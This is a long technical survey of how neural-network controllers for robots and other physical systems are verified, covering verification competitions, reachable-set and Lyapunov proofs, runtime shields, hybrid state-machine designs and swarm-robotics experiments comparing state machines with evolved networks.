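A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one or for a counterexample that doesn't hold up. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers, while α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck had none and came second, although two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them. Most tools also treat numbers as exact, whereas a robot's computer rounds them.

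The more basic limitation is that these tasks don't include the robot. Suppose a tool proves that a network always brakes fully when an obstacle is less than a metre away. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and can slow by only 1 metre per second each second, it needs 2 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle even though the proof is correct. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out a similar problem with aircraft. Several papers had verified properties of networks for ACAS X, the wider family of collision-avoidance systems, before other researchers found flight paths on which the networks' advice leads to near collisions.

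### Following the robot through time

A proof about the closed loop needs a specification in physical units. Signal temporal logic, which Manganaris and colleagues include in their survey, adds measured quantities and time intervals to ordinary temporal logic. An engineer can use it to write "whenever a person is within 2 metres, the speed falls below 0.01 metres per second within half a second". The step-based formula for the three-state robot could not express this requirement.

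To check such a requirement, a tool can calculate reachable sets. It starts with every state the robot might be in, for example all positions in a small square. It bounds the network's commands for that set, then uses equations of motion to bound every state the robot could pass through until the next command. The set it ends with becomes the starting set for the next cycle. If none of these sets touches an obstacle, no run that begins in the original set can hit one during the period covered.

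The errors in a tool's computed range can build up quickly. Suppose a robot starts at position *x*, within 1 metre of a charging station at 0, and in each cycle moves half of the remaining distance to the station. Its position after one cycle is *x* − 0.5*x*, and after ten cycles it is within a millimetre of the station. A tool that treats the two terms as independent subtracts a number between −0.5 and 0.5 from a number between −1 and 1, and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten cycles, its range extends 58 metres in each direction. Practical tools track how the command depends on the position, which cancels most of this error but not all of it.

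In 2026, four tools worked on twelve systems with trained controllers in a closed-loop competition, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results. These are some of the systems:

| System | Hidden neurons | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that keeps its distance | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
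| Simple car model that drives to a target | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor that rises to a set height | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not |
| Cart that balances a pole | Not stated | 10 s | Only CORA proved it, for a smaller starting region |
| Spacecraft that approaches another | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

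The quadrotor's state has twelve variables, and the proof covers starting positions and speeds that vary by up to 0.4 in each of six dimensions. CROWN-Reach had to divide this region into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range in each dimension was a hundred times smaller, a region with a trillionth of the original volume.

None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Among those whose size Sasaki and colleagues give, the largest single network with a completed proof has 500 neurons. Besides size, the frequency of commands can be an obstacle. The cart's controller issues a new command every 0.02 seconds, so a tool has to repeat its calculation 500 times, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because of this. For the spacecraft, they blame the specification, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance. CORA's reachable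 set for the spacecraft grew uncontrollably, although simulations looked fine. Ladner and colleagues' competition handles increasingly complex tasks, but the list of systems that the closed-loop tools could prove safe or unsafe hardly changed between 2025 and 2026.

The tools also found faults. Three tools showed that an airplane controller leaves its permitted range. The VerticalCAS benchmark advises a pilot whether to climb or descend. The previous advice determines which of its nine networks gives the next advice, so in effect a nine-state machine chooses between trained networks. For two of the four starting climb rates, the aircraft comes too close to another aircraft even if the pilot always reacts moderately. For one starting climb rate, it stays clear even if the pilot always reacts in the way that brings the two aircraft closest together at each step. The original specification requires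 checking every possible sequence of pilot reactions, which none of the tools did.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

If a network's structure makes it hard to verify, one solution is to train a different network. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the network receives one state at a time, chooses an action and gets a reward. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues instead give the network a set of slightly disturbed states and use bound propagation to calculate a set that encloses all of its possible actions. Training rewards good actions but also penalises a large set of possible actions, so the network learns to respond similarly to similar inputs.

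Wendl and colleagues could verify the resulting controllers for input disturbances up to nine times larger than with standard reinforcement learning. That is the best case rather than an average. The closed-loop competition includes a direct comparison on a simple wheeled robot that has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The two controllers have the same structure, with two layers of 64 neurons:

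| Tool | Time for the standard controller | Time for the set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 7.6 s |

CROWN-Reach had to split the starting region into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the other. Both controllers meet the specification, so the difference is in how easily a tool can prove that they do. This weakens part of the case for calculated weights. A hand-designed network is easy to verify because its designer built it that way, but training can also make a network easier to verify, to some extent. However, a trained network is not guaranteed in advance to pass verification, whereas every network built by the threshold construction follows its table.

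### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers five seconds is of limited use for a robot that runs all day. Teuber and colleagues point out that the safety of a cruise control system must not depend on the length of the trip. Extending the reachable sets doesn't solve this, because the errors grow with every cycle. The alternative is an argument like the induction for the threshold network, where the proof of a single step covers all later ones.

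Engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove stability, meaning that the robot settles at a target and stays near it. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares the function to stored energy. It assigns every state a number *V* that is smallest at the target and falls along every path the system can take. For the robot at the charging station, *V* = *x*² works. Each cycle halves *x*, so *V* falls to a quarter of its previous value, (0.5*x*)² = 0.25*x*². This proves that the robot approaches the station forever, although the crude reachable sets had spread over more than 100 metres after ten cycles.

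Few robots have a Lyapunov function that simple. Abate describes a cycle in which one program uses sample states to train a network to serve as the function, and a solver checks whether the conditions hold for every state of the model. The cycle can train the robot's controller at the same time.

α,β-CROWN can do the checking. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to combine the controller, the equations of motion and the Lyapunov function into a single calculation, which the tool then bounds like any other network. For a standard test system, the Van der Pol oscillator, the condition is that *V* falls at every state where

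*c*₁ ≤ *V* ≤ *c*₂.

If this condition holds, a system that starts in the shell can't leave through the outer boundary, because *V* would have to rise. It must eventually reach the inner region, where *V* is less than *c*₁. The condition leaves out the inner region because *V* stops falling at the target, so the proof shows that the system gets close to the target and stays close, but not that it reaches it exactly. If a tool also proves that *V* falls by at least *r* per second, the system reaches the inner region within (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/*r* seconds, which is a liveness property with a deadline.

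The 2026 network competition included 80 tasks of this type for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 and found counterexamples for the other 12. No other tool proved any, although the network has only 275 parameters and a small trained network approximates the physical equations of the quadrotor's motion. Another twelve tasks test whether a system that starts in a safe region can ever leave it, for control problems with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all twelve and showed that half of the claimed safe regions were wrong.

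Teuber and colleagues demonstrate their method, VerSAILLE, mainly on a car that approaches another from behind. An engineer first writes a control envelope, a rule that gives the permitted actions in each situation. The engineer then uses the proof assistant KeYmaera X to prove that a car that stays within the envelope never crashes, however long it drives. Another program, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula relating sensor readings to permitted accelerations. Finally, a verifier checks that the trained network satisfies this formula for every reading in the region the proof covers.

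In a simplified version, the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. If it is closing at 10 metres per second, it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to match the other car's speed. With a gap of 12 metres, it may coast until the next decision, because 11 metres will remain. With a gap of 10.5 metres, coasting would leave 9.5, so it has to brake. As long as the network chooses within these limits, the gap at the next decision is large enough for emergency braking, so the induction continues.

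Because speed appears squared, the formula isn't linear, and most verifiers at the time accepted only linear ones. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which uses existing tools for linear properties to check nonlinear ones. It can also list all regions where the network breaks the rule, which shows where more training or a fallback controller is needed. They applied it to aircraft collision avoidance and steering as well as cruise control. General tools can now handle some nonlinear problems too. In the 2026 network verification competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 nonlinear cruise-control tasks.

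Like the three-state robot's table, the envelope is an explicit specification, but it leaves room for training to improve comfort or save energy because it doesn't prescribe one next state in every situation. So a designer can have a readable specification, and a proof that a network obeys it, without calculating any weights by hand.

### The model behind the proof

Closed-loop proofs cover things that a proof about a state machine leaves out, such as speed, distance and the time a robot takes to stop, but they depend on equations for the robot and its surroundings. In Teuber and colleagues' example, the proof holds for a trip of any length, but only while the car in front drives at a constant speed. The cruise-control benchmark in Sasaki and colleagues' competition includes a braking car, but covers only five seconds.

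Small details of the model can change the result. One of the closed-loop tools, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously, while the other three assume updates at fixed intervals. Those three proved that a controller for swinging a pendulum towards the upright position meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found that the same network fails with continuous updates. The pick-and-place machine described earlier had control cycles about five times longer than its simulation, so a similar timing mismatch between model and robot is plausible in practice.

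Abate notes that engineers often know a system's equations or parameters only in part. They can account for some of this uncertainty by proving the property for a range of values, such as every friction coefficient between two limits, but the reachable sets then grow faster. They can also replace the system with a simplified finite model, but the algorithms either take a long time to find a small model or quickly produce a huge one. The competition benchmarks give most networks the exact state of the system, whereas a physical robot has to estimate it from its sensors.

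Another gap is that the controllers in the closed-loop competition are feedforward networks, which have no memory. The robot that stops for people needs memory to keep waiting for a reset after the person has left. VerticalCAS also needs some memory, which its designers put outside the networks as a record of the previous advice. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for this arrangement, so their developers wrote special programs for it.

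The three-state robot, by contrast, hardly needs a verification tool for its closed loop, because its controller can only switch the motor on or off. Suppose it drives at 1 metre per second, a control cycle takes 0.1 seconds, and the brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second squared. The controller reads a "person" signal at most one cycle after it arrives, and the motor is off at most one cycle later. The robot travels up to 0.2 metres in that time and up to another 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres while braking, so it stops within 0.45 metres of where it was when the signal arrived. The engineer has to measure the brakes and the cycle time, but this one-line calculation covers every stop from that speed.

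There is no such shortcut for the quadrotor, which stays in the air only because its controller continually adjusts several forces. A three-state table could decide when the quadrotor should land, but another controller would have to fly it.

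## Studies of controllers that join a state machine to trained networks

One compromise, drawn from the quadrotor example, is for the designer to write down the decisions and train only the movement. The three-state robot can work this way too, though so far its Work state only switches the motor on. Suppose a trained network now drives the robot to a shelf and steers around obstacles, and a gate sets the network's commands to zero unless the Work unit is active.

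After "person", the wheels still get no power until a "reset" and a "go", because the proof of this property doesn't depend on what happens in Work. The designer can retrain or replace the driving network without repeating the proof. But the table of states doesn't determine whether the robot reaches the shelf or hits something on the way. Each layer of the robot needs its own evidence:

| Layer | Possible guarantee | Evidence |
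|---|---|---|
| Person sensor | A maximum failure rate | Tests |
| Idle, Work and Stop | No drive command after "person" until "reset" and "go" | Proof about the table |
| Gate | The driving network has no effect outside Work | Inspection of a single multiplication |
| Driving network | Reaches the shelf without hitting obstacles | Constrained training, verification or a check at runtime, each with a model of the robot |
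| Wheels and brakes | Stops within 0.45 metres from 1 metre per second | Measurement |

Most research on combined controllers concerns the driving network and its connection to the explicit layer above it.

### An automaton that selects networks

Some tasks need more than one driving network. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor and has to fetch a part from the left end, then deliver it to the right end. It has to drive left from its starting point at first, but right when it passes that point again with the part. A network that receives only the robot's position gives one command for each position, so training cannot make it do both.

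Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, combine many small networks with an automaton that tracks how far the task has progressed. They divide the robot's possible positions and headings into cells and the possible control rules into ranges. Each network belongs to one cell and one range. They can train the networks before they know the task, the map or the robot's exact dynamics.

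Once someone supplies a task, the program selects networks in four steps:

1. It translates the temporal-logic formula into a finite automaton. For the corridor, the automaton's states could be "nothing fetched", "part fetched" and "delivered".
2. It calculates the probability that the robot moves from each cell to each other cell under each range of control rules.
3. It combines every cell with every automaton state, so that "middle of the corridor, nothing fetched" and "middle of the corridor, part fetched" become separate situations.
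4. It works backwards from the deadline to find the network with the best chance of success in each situation.

The last step needs the deadline because the best choice of network can depend on how many steps are left. For example, in a cell next to the goal, network A reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is, while network B reaches it with probability 0.95 and otherwise hits an obstacle. B is better with one step left, but with two steps left the program should choose A first and use B only if A fails. This succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995.

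The formulas must describe tasks that a robot can complete or fail within a finite number of steps, such as "deliver the part within 50 steps". This rules out tasks such as "keep returning to the charger forever".

In *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) combine networks that are already trained, whereas Sun and Shoukry constrain the networks during training. Each network drives the system towards a particular region, and the method combines them so that the system reaches and avoids regions in the order a formula requires. This suits a designer who already has working controllers.

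### Keeping the weights within a permitted range

The calculated probabilities apply to a network only if its control rule stays within its assigned range. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, so Sun and Shoukry correct the weights with a step called projection.

Projection relies on the fact that a relu network is made of straight pieces. Suppose a network sets a robot's speed in metres per second from the gap *x* to an obstacle, which is between 0 and 2 metres:

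speed = 0.4 relu(*x*) + 0.3 relu(*x* − 1).

For gaps up to 1 metre, this is the line 0.4*x*, and for larger gaps it is 0.7*x* − 0.3. Suppose the permitted range contains all lines with a slope between 0 and 0.5 and a constant between −0.5 and 0. On any of these lines, the speed is at most 0.5*x*, so a robot that updates its command every second can never cover more than half the remaining gap before the next update.

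The second piece of the network is too steep. Reducing the weight of 0.3 to 0.1 changes this piece to 0.5*x* − 0.1, which is permitted, and lowers the speed at 2 metres from 1.1 to 0.9. Reducing the other weight from 0.4 to 0.2 would also give a slope of 0.5, but it would lower the speed at 2 metres to 0.7. Projection makes the first correction because it is meant to change the network's output as little as possible.

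Sun and Shoukry change only the weights of the output layer. The hidden layers determine where each straight piece begins and ends, so these boundaries stay fixed, and the slopes and constants of the pieces depend linearly on the output weights. The correction is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Finding all the pieces can take a long time for a large network, which is one reason to use many small networks.

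Restricting a network to a range of control rules only helps with safety if someone knows which ranges are safe. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, find the safe ranges by calculating where every control rule in a range could take the robot from every point in a cell. If some rule in the range leads from that cell to an obstacle, they exclude that range for that cell. If no range remains, the cell is unsafe, and the robot may not start in it. Projecting each network onto a remaining range then guarantees that the modeled robot stays safe indefinitely. This guarantee holds whatever the training data and rewards, because projection comes after training.

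The 2021 method offers no such guarantee that the robot reaches its goal, because a rule can stay in a safe range and still drive the robot in circles. Sun and Shoukry therefore use the model to find promising ranges, train the networks within them, and then verify whether the robot arrives. If it doesn't, they may have to retrain only some of the local networks. Finally, they join the local networks into one large network, in which hand-designed layers with fixed weights select the active part.

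### How much the guarantee covers on a robot

The 2022 method gives a probability of completing the whole task, including reaching the goal. The calculation treats the robot as if it were always at the centre of its cell and used the rule in the middle of its range. Sun and Shoukry prove that this changes the probability of success by at most

*H* × *Z* × Δ,

where *H* is the number of steps, *Z* is the number of automaton states, and Δ shrinks in proportion to the sizes of the cells and ranges.

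For a task with 35 steps and three automaton states, Δ would have to be below about 0.0001 to make the probability accurate to one percentage point. Making Δ this small can take a lot of computation. Sun and Shoukry's simulated wheeled robot has three state variables and four control parameters, so halving the sizes of the cells and ranges halves Δ but gives 2³ × 2⁴ = 128 times as many combinations. They don't calculate the bound for their experiments, so the successful runs don't come with a guaranteed probability.

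The program does not have to train a network for every combination in advance. For the simulated robot, Sun and Shoukry trained 658 networks, each with a single hidden layer of six neurons, on one map in about 40 minutes. They then tested the robot on five new maps, and it reached the goal on all five without hitting an obstacle. On one of these maps, the robot's path took 35 steps and needed 28 networks that had not been trained. The program started each from the most similar existing network and trained all 28 in 10.5 seconds.

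Sun and Shoukry also ran their method on PiCar, a small car with a Raspberry Pi. When they removed part of an obstacle after the first lap, the program selected different networks and found a better path. In another test, the car had to pass obstacles on three new maps by routes that none of its four training maps required. Their program succeeded on all three, while a network trained with PEARL, a method for adapting to new tasks, produced unsafe paths even after 100 practice runs on each map. Their program had an advantage in this comparison because it receives the new map and plans a route on it, while PEARL has to infer what has changed from its practice runs.

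These experiments barely test the automaton's memory. Apart from the laps, the tasks only require the car to reach a goal and avoid obstacles. Until the car arrives, its position and the remaining time are enough to choose the next command, so nothing like the corridor problem occurs. The experiments also avoided errors from onboard sensors by using a motion-capture system to measure the car's position. Sun and Shoukry name rich sensor data and multiple robots as topics for future research.

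### Supervising an unreliable network

Projection requires access to a network's weights. Another approach works with any network and limits when it has control. *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (Sprague and Ögren, 2018) uses a behaviour tree with three branches. At every step, the tree first checks whether the system is too close to an unsafe region. If it is, an emergency controller takes over. If not, the tree checks whether the network has used up its time. If it has, a conventional controller designed from equations finishes the task. Otherwise, the network has control.

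The emergency controller stops the robot if the network steers it towards a cliff, and the time limit ends the attempt if the network steers it back and forth without getting anywhere. The network can add at most that much time, so the whole system still reaches its goal within a known time.

The proof requires the emergency controller to have a buffer zone around the unsafe region, wide enough that the network cannot drive the system across it in one step, before the tree checks again. It also requires that the conventional controller always reach the goal from where the emergency controller leaves the system, without triggering the emergency controller on the way. Otherwise the two controllers could undo each other's actions forever. For example, the emergency controller might back a robot away from the edge of a loading dock, and the conventional controller might then drive it straight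 back to the edge.

To prevent this, Sprague and Ögren use two limits. The emergency controller starts when the system crosses the outer limit and keeps control until the system is inside the inner one. It therefore needs one bit of memory, much like the Stop state, to record that it is still moving the system to safety.

Sprague and Ögren tested the tree in simulation on a cart that has to swing a pole upright. They trained the network on about 355,000 examples from calculated optimal movements. Impulse here measures the total control effort:

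| Controller | Time to finish | Impulse |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 10.2 s | 3.70 |
| Network alone | 10.3 s | 3.73 |
| Conventional controller alone | 20.2 s | 8.40 |
| Behaviour tree with all three | 14.8 s | 4.48 |

The tree kept most of the network's reduction in effort and about half of its reduction in time. It always used the conventional controller near the upright position, where the network was imprecise.

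However, the proof only holds if the cart has a lot of space. The conventional controller may move the cart up to 31 pole lengths from the centre, or more if the cart's motor is strong. The emergency controller must not interrupt it within that distance, and in the worst case needs at least another 62 pole lengths to stop the cart. In the run that demonstrates the emergency controller, the limit is only 4 pole lengths. That run looks successful, but the proof that the cart always finishes doesn't cover it, because with such a tight limit the emergency controller could interrupt the conventional one.

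A runtime shield intervenes in individual commands. It lets a command through if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. For the three-state robot, a shield could limit the speed *v* so that the robot can always stop within the clear distance ahead. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is

0.2*v* + *v*²/4.

The shield lets the network drive at up to 1 metre per second when 0.45 metres are clear, but limits it to 0.58 metres per second when only 0.2 metres are clear. A monitor is simpler than a shield because it only detects a violation, and another part of the controller has to respond.

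The shield's guarantee depends on the distance sensor and the brakes, not on the network. Sun and Shoukry object that existing methods for restricting a network's commands can be slow to compute, or need particular controller structures or assumptions about the model. A shield can also be too cautious. If its design assumes very weak brakes, the robot may never enter a narrow aisle, so it stays safe but fails the requirement "reaches the shelf".

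### Correcting every error in a finite table

A network is easier to correct if it has only finitely many possible inputs. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) starts with a controller that a program has computed from a specification. The program divides the robot's possible states into cells and calculates which cells each command could lead to. It then solves a game against disturbances, similar to the one in reactive synthesis, and stores the commands that guarantee success from each cell.

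The resulting table can be far too large for a robot's onboard computer. For a simulated car with five state variables, it takes up 47 gigabytes. Majumdar and colleagues train a network to reproduce the table, run the network on every cell from which the controller can guarantee success, and record the cells where the network gives an invalid command. The deployed controller checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if the current cell isn't on it. It therefore gives a valid command in every cell where the original table did, so the original guarantee still holds.

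The training has to allow for several valid commands. If an obstacle lies straight ahead and a robot can avoid it by steering to −2 or 2, a network trained to predict the average would steer to 0, into the obstacle. Majumdar and colleagues instead train the network to score every possible command, and the controller uses the highest-scoring one.

Without the list, the network made errors in 0.002 to 3.6 percent of cells, depending on the system. The highest rate was for a car with four state variables that makes a decision every half second. If the car visited all cells equally often, the network would give an invalid command about every 14 seconds, so an average accuracy of 96 percent would not guarantee safety.

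For the car with five state variables, Majumdar and colleagues report that the network needs about 1.5 megabytes, a reduction by a factor of more than 30,000. This figure appears to leave out the exceptions, since two other networks with very different numbers of exceptions have the same reported size. The five-variable car's network is wrong in 0.45 percent of cells. If these exceptions have as many valid commands as the other cells, storing them would take about 210 megabytes. The total reduction would then be a factor of a little over 200, which is still large but may not be enough for a small microcontroller. Storing only one valid command per exception would save more.

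The corrected network is only as trustworthy as the table. In these experiments, the model behind the table came from sampled movements, so it is correct only with a certain confidence. Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on mathematical models of cars, a pendulum and another mechanical system, not on physical robots.

The three-state robot's nine-cell table is already smaller than any network that could replace it, so compressing it would not help. The method is useful for the lower-level driving controller, where combinations of position, heading and speed can produce millions of cells.

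### A network inside a formally modelled program

Even a correct network can cause problems if the surrounding program misuses its output. *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, by Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, therefore models the network together with the rest of the software. It extends RoboChart, the state-machine notation from the University of York, with a component for trained ReLU networks.

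Attala and colleagues use the example of a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. In the original program, four state machines work together, and one of them calculates a correction from the robot's tilt. They replace this one with a network that has the same two inputs and one output. They leave the other three unchanged, including the one that sets the motor speeds.

They give the network a precise meaning in CSP, the mathematical language that also defines RoboChart's state machines. Each neuron is a small process that receives numbers, adds up their weighted values and sends on the result. They hide the signals between neurons, so only the network's inputs and outputs matter to the other components. A proof can then cover the whole program, and for this they combine Isabelle, a proof assistant, with Marabou, a verification tool for networks.

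A trained network rarely gives exactly the same numbers as the component it replaces, so Attala and colleagues define conformance with a precision parameter that sets the largest acceptable numerical deviation. This is weaker than the exact agreement between the threshold network and its table, and whether it is enough depends on how the program uses the network's output.

Suppose a network in the three-state robot replaces the component that measures the distance to the nearest person. The robot generates the symbol "person" when this distance is below 2 metres. If the network's result can be up to 0.1 metres higher than the old component's, it may output 2.05 metres for someone the old component placed at 1.95, and the robot keeps driving. Raising the limit to 2.1 metres ensures that the robot stops in every case where it would have stopped before. The designer can make this correction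 only if the network's maximum error is known.

The deviation also measures how much the network differs from the old component, not whether either is correct. If the old component missed people behind a glass door, a network that closely matches it will probably miss them too.

The network in the Segway example has only one hidden neuron and one output neuron, so it computes little more than a weighted sum of its two inputs with a cut-off. The example shows how the method works, but it is no evidence that the method can handle a network with hundreds of neurons, each of which would add processes to the model.

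### Networks made from formulas, and networks that imitate automata

*Automated Synthesis of Verified Neural Network Controllers from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (O'Quinn and Taylor, 2025) describes a pipeline that turns a temporal-logic formula into a verified deep network. O'Quinn and Taylor state that the network satisfies all specified safety and liveness properties by construction. They intend the pipeline for critical infrastructure, such as industrial control systems, rather than robots.

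A guarantee of this kind covers only what the formula describes. For the three-state robot, it could cover the stopping distance only if the formula referred to distances and the pipeline had a model of the brakes. For formulas about symbols and commands, reactive synthesis followed by the threshold construction already gives the same guarantee, so a deep network would need some other advantage, such as handling continuous inputs.

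A network trained to imitate an automaton may look like one built directly from it, but some of its transitions may be wrong. Imitation training rewards a close match on examples, so it can stop before every transition is correct. Majumdar and colleagues' networks had this problem before correction, and so did Dhayalkar's trained networks.

Using a language model to turn an ordinary-language instruction into an automaton adds another uncertain step. For example, given the instruction "stop when a person comes near and wait until I say so", the model might produce an automaton that continues after any press of "go", without requiring a reset. A person who reads the automaton can notice this mistake, and a model checker can find it if someone has separately written down the correct requirement. But if a network is then trained to imitate the automaton, neither check applies to the network,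 which could restart after "go" even though the automaton does not.

For a small machine with exact binary states, an engineer can close this gap by testing every combination of state and input. The three-state robot has only 24 combinations, including those with several active inputs or none. Such testing doesn't work for a network with smooth neurons, whose errors can build up over many steps, or for one that receives camera images directly. Keeping the automaton as a separate component avoids having to prove that a network has learned it.

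## Experiments comparing state machines with trained or evolved networks

Keeping the automaton separate makes a controller easier to check, but it might also affect how well the robot does its job. Testing this requires running both kinds of controller on the same robot and the same task. Many such experiments come from IRIDIA, a swarm robotics laboratory at the Université libre de Bruxelles. Its state machines run as ordinary software, without neurons.

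### Five tasks for twenty robots

IRIDIA's robot is the e-puck, which has two wheels, is 7 centimetres across, and senses obstacles, light, the shade of the floor and other e-pucks nearby. *AutoMoDe* introduced a program that builds state machines for the e-puck from twelve prewritten modules. Six are behaviours, such as "explore", "stop" and "move towards the light", which serve as states. The other six are conditions for a transition, such as "the floor is black". An optimiser tries combinations in a simulator and keeps the one that scores best. A machine can have at most four states, each with at most four outgoing transitions.

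These machines are probabilistic. If several conditions hold at once, the program picks a transition at random, and one of the modules is a transition with a fixed probability. In one example, a robot stops when it reaches black floor and then has a 0.25 probability of leaving the stop state in each 0.1-second control cycle, so it stands still for 0.4 seconds on average. A Stop state with such an exit may suit a swarm, but it would be useless for the robot that stops for people.

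*An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared the first version of this program, Vanilla, with EvoStick, which evolves neural networks. EvoStick starts with 100 random networks, keeps the best 20, replaces the rest with mutated copies of those, and repeats. Each network connects 24 inputs directly to the two wheels through 50 adjustable numbers and has no memory. Both programs could use 200,000 simulated runs per task.

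Five doctoral students also took part. Each invented one task, wrote an unrestricted program for a second, and built a state machine for a third from Vanilla's modules. They had four hours per program and could test only in simulation. For each method and task, one controller then ran ten times on a group of 20 real e-pucks, for 200 runs in total.

| Task | Vanilla's state machine against EvoStick's network, on real robots |
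|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter that is open on one side | State machine significantly better |
| Spread out but stay connected | Network better |
| Cover the arena except for three black areas | Within a few centimetres of each other |
| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | State machine significantly better; the network failed completely in 4 of 10 runs |
| Gather on a black circle | State machine significantly better |

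Over all five tasks, the students' state machines did best and Vanilla's came second. EvoStick's networks and the students' unrestricted programs were significantly worse than both. In the task that the network won, Vanilla's state machine, rather than the network, lost a lot of performance on the real robots. The arena for that task has no light or floor markings, so several of the modules had nothing to respond to, which may have contributed to the loss.

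*AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) added 150 runs comparing Vanilla and the students' state machines with Chocolate, a program that uses the same modules and a better optimiser. Chocolate beat both. The researchers left EvoStick out of this second round because it had clearly lost the first, so the round doesn't show whether Chocolate would also have beaten EvoStick's network at spreading out.

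The study was fairer than most because the students didn't know how the automatic methods worked when they invented the tasks, and nobody adjusted either method to a task. But each method supplied only one controller per task, so the ten runs measure how consistently that controller performs, not how often the method produces a good one.

The score for the third task depends only on where the robots are at the end of the two minutes, so it doesn't measure safety, even though the task sounds like a safety requirement. A robot on a black area at that moment doesn't count towards the coverage, but a swarm could drive across the forbidden areas for 119 seconds, leave in the last second, and still get full marks. A safety property such as "no robot ever enters a black area" would need a different score or a proof.

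### How much performance disappears outside the simulator

EvoStick is a basic method, so perhaps a more advanced one would have produced better networks. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested nine ways of evolving networks, including some that add hidden neurons and some that allow feedback. It also tested Chocolate and a random walk, in which robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle and then turn by a random amount. Each design method produced ten controllers, instead of one, for each of five missions with 20 e-pucks.

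In simulation, the evolved networks performed about as well as Chocolate's state machines, and sometimes better. On the real robots, they were all significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The advanced methods had no practical advantage over EvoStick, even though some of them could evolve feedback, so EvoStick's lack of memory probably isn't the main reason for its poor results.

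Hasselmann and colleagues don't give the size of the loss as a single number, but Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, do so for two missions, foraging and gathering on one of two black areas. The table shows the average share of the simulated score that disappeared on real robots, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Method | Designed in the usual simulator | Designed in a second simulator |
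|---|---|---|
| Chocolate (state machine) | 29% (20–38) | 25% (13–37) |
| EvoStick (network) | 81% (74–88) | 86% (80–92) |

With the average loss for its type of controller, a state machine that makes 100 foraging trips in simulation would make 71 in reality, and a network that also makes 100 in simulation would make 19. Changing to the second simulator, which models the robots differently, hardly affected the losses, so a flaw peculiar to the first simulator can't explain them.

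Ligot and Birattari also collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies and compared their scores in simulation and on real robots. The squared errors imply that a typical evolved network scored about six times as high in simulation as on the robots. The simulated score was typically off by about 32 percent for state machines and behaviour trees, and by about 28 percent for controllers written by people.

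Ligot and Birattari used the simulator in which controllers had been designed to predict which of two would do better in reality. The predictions were right for 47 percent of 43,520 pairs, slightly worse than chance. When they tested the controllers in a different simulator, the predictions were right for 54 percent of all pairs, and for 67 percent of pairs that came from different kinds of design method. A comparison between a state machine and a network should therefore at least use a simulator in which neither was designed, and preferably the robot itself.

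### States or restrictions

The Brussels researchers attribute the difference to overfitting. An optimiser with a lot of freedom adapts the controller to every detail of the simulator, including those that are wrong. In the simulator, for example, robots slip along walls and past each other, while real e-pucks tend to get stuck. A network that presses the robot against a wall may do well in simulation, and nothing in the evolution penalises it. Chocolate can't easily produce this behaviour, because every module that moves the robot also steers it away from obstacles. With only twelve modules and four states, Chocolate also has fewer ways to fit the simulator's errors.

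The random walk, which nobody had optimised, scored about the same in simulation and reality. Hasselmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulator is reasonably accurate, but it is a weak sign because a random walk makes little use of the sensors and doesn't depend on how robots move as a group.

The doctoral students' results are better evidence. Their unrestricted programs contained no evolved weights but still lost more performance on the real robots than the state machines the same students built from modules. This suggests that restricting the controller to modules matters more than whether it is code or a neural network. However, there were only five students, and all of them wrote the unrestricted program on the first day and built the state machine on the second, so practice may have helped the state machines.

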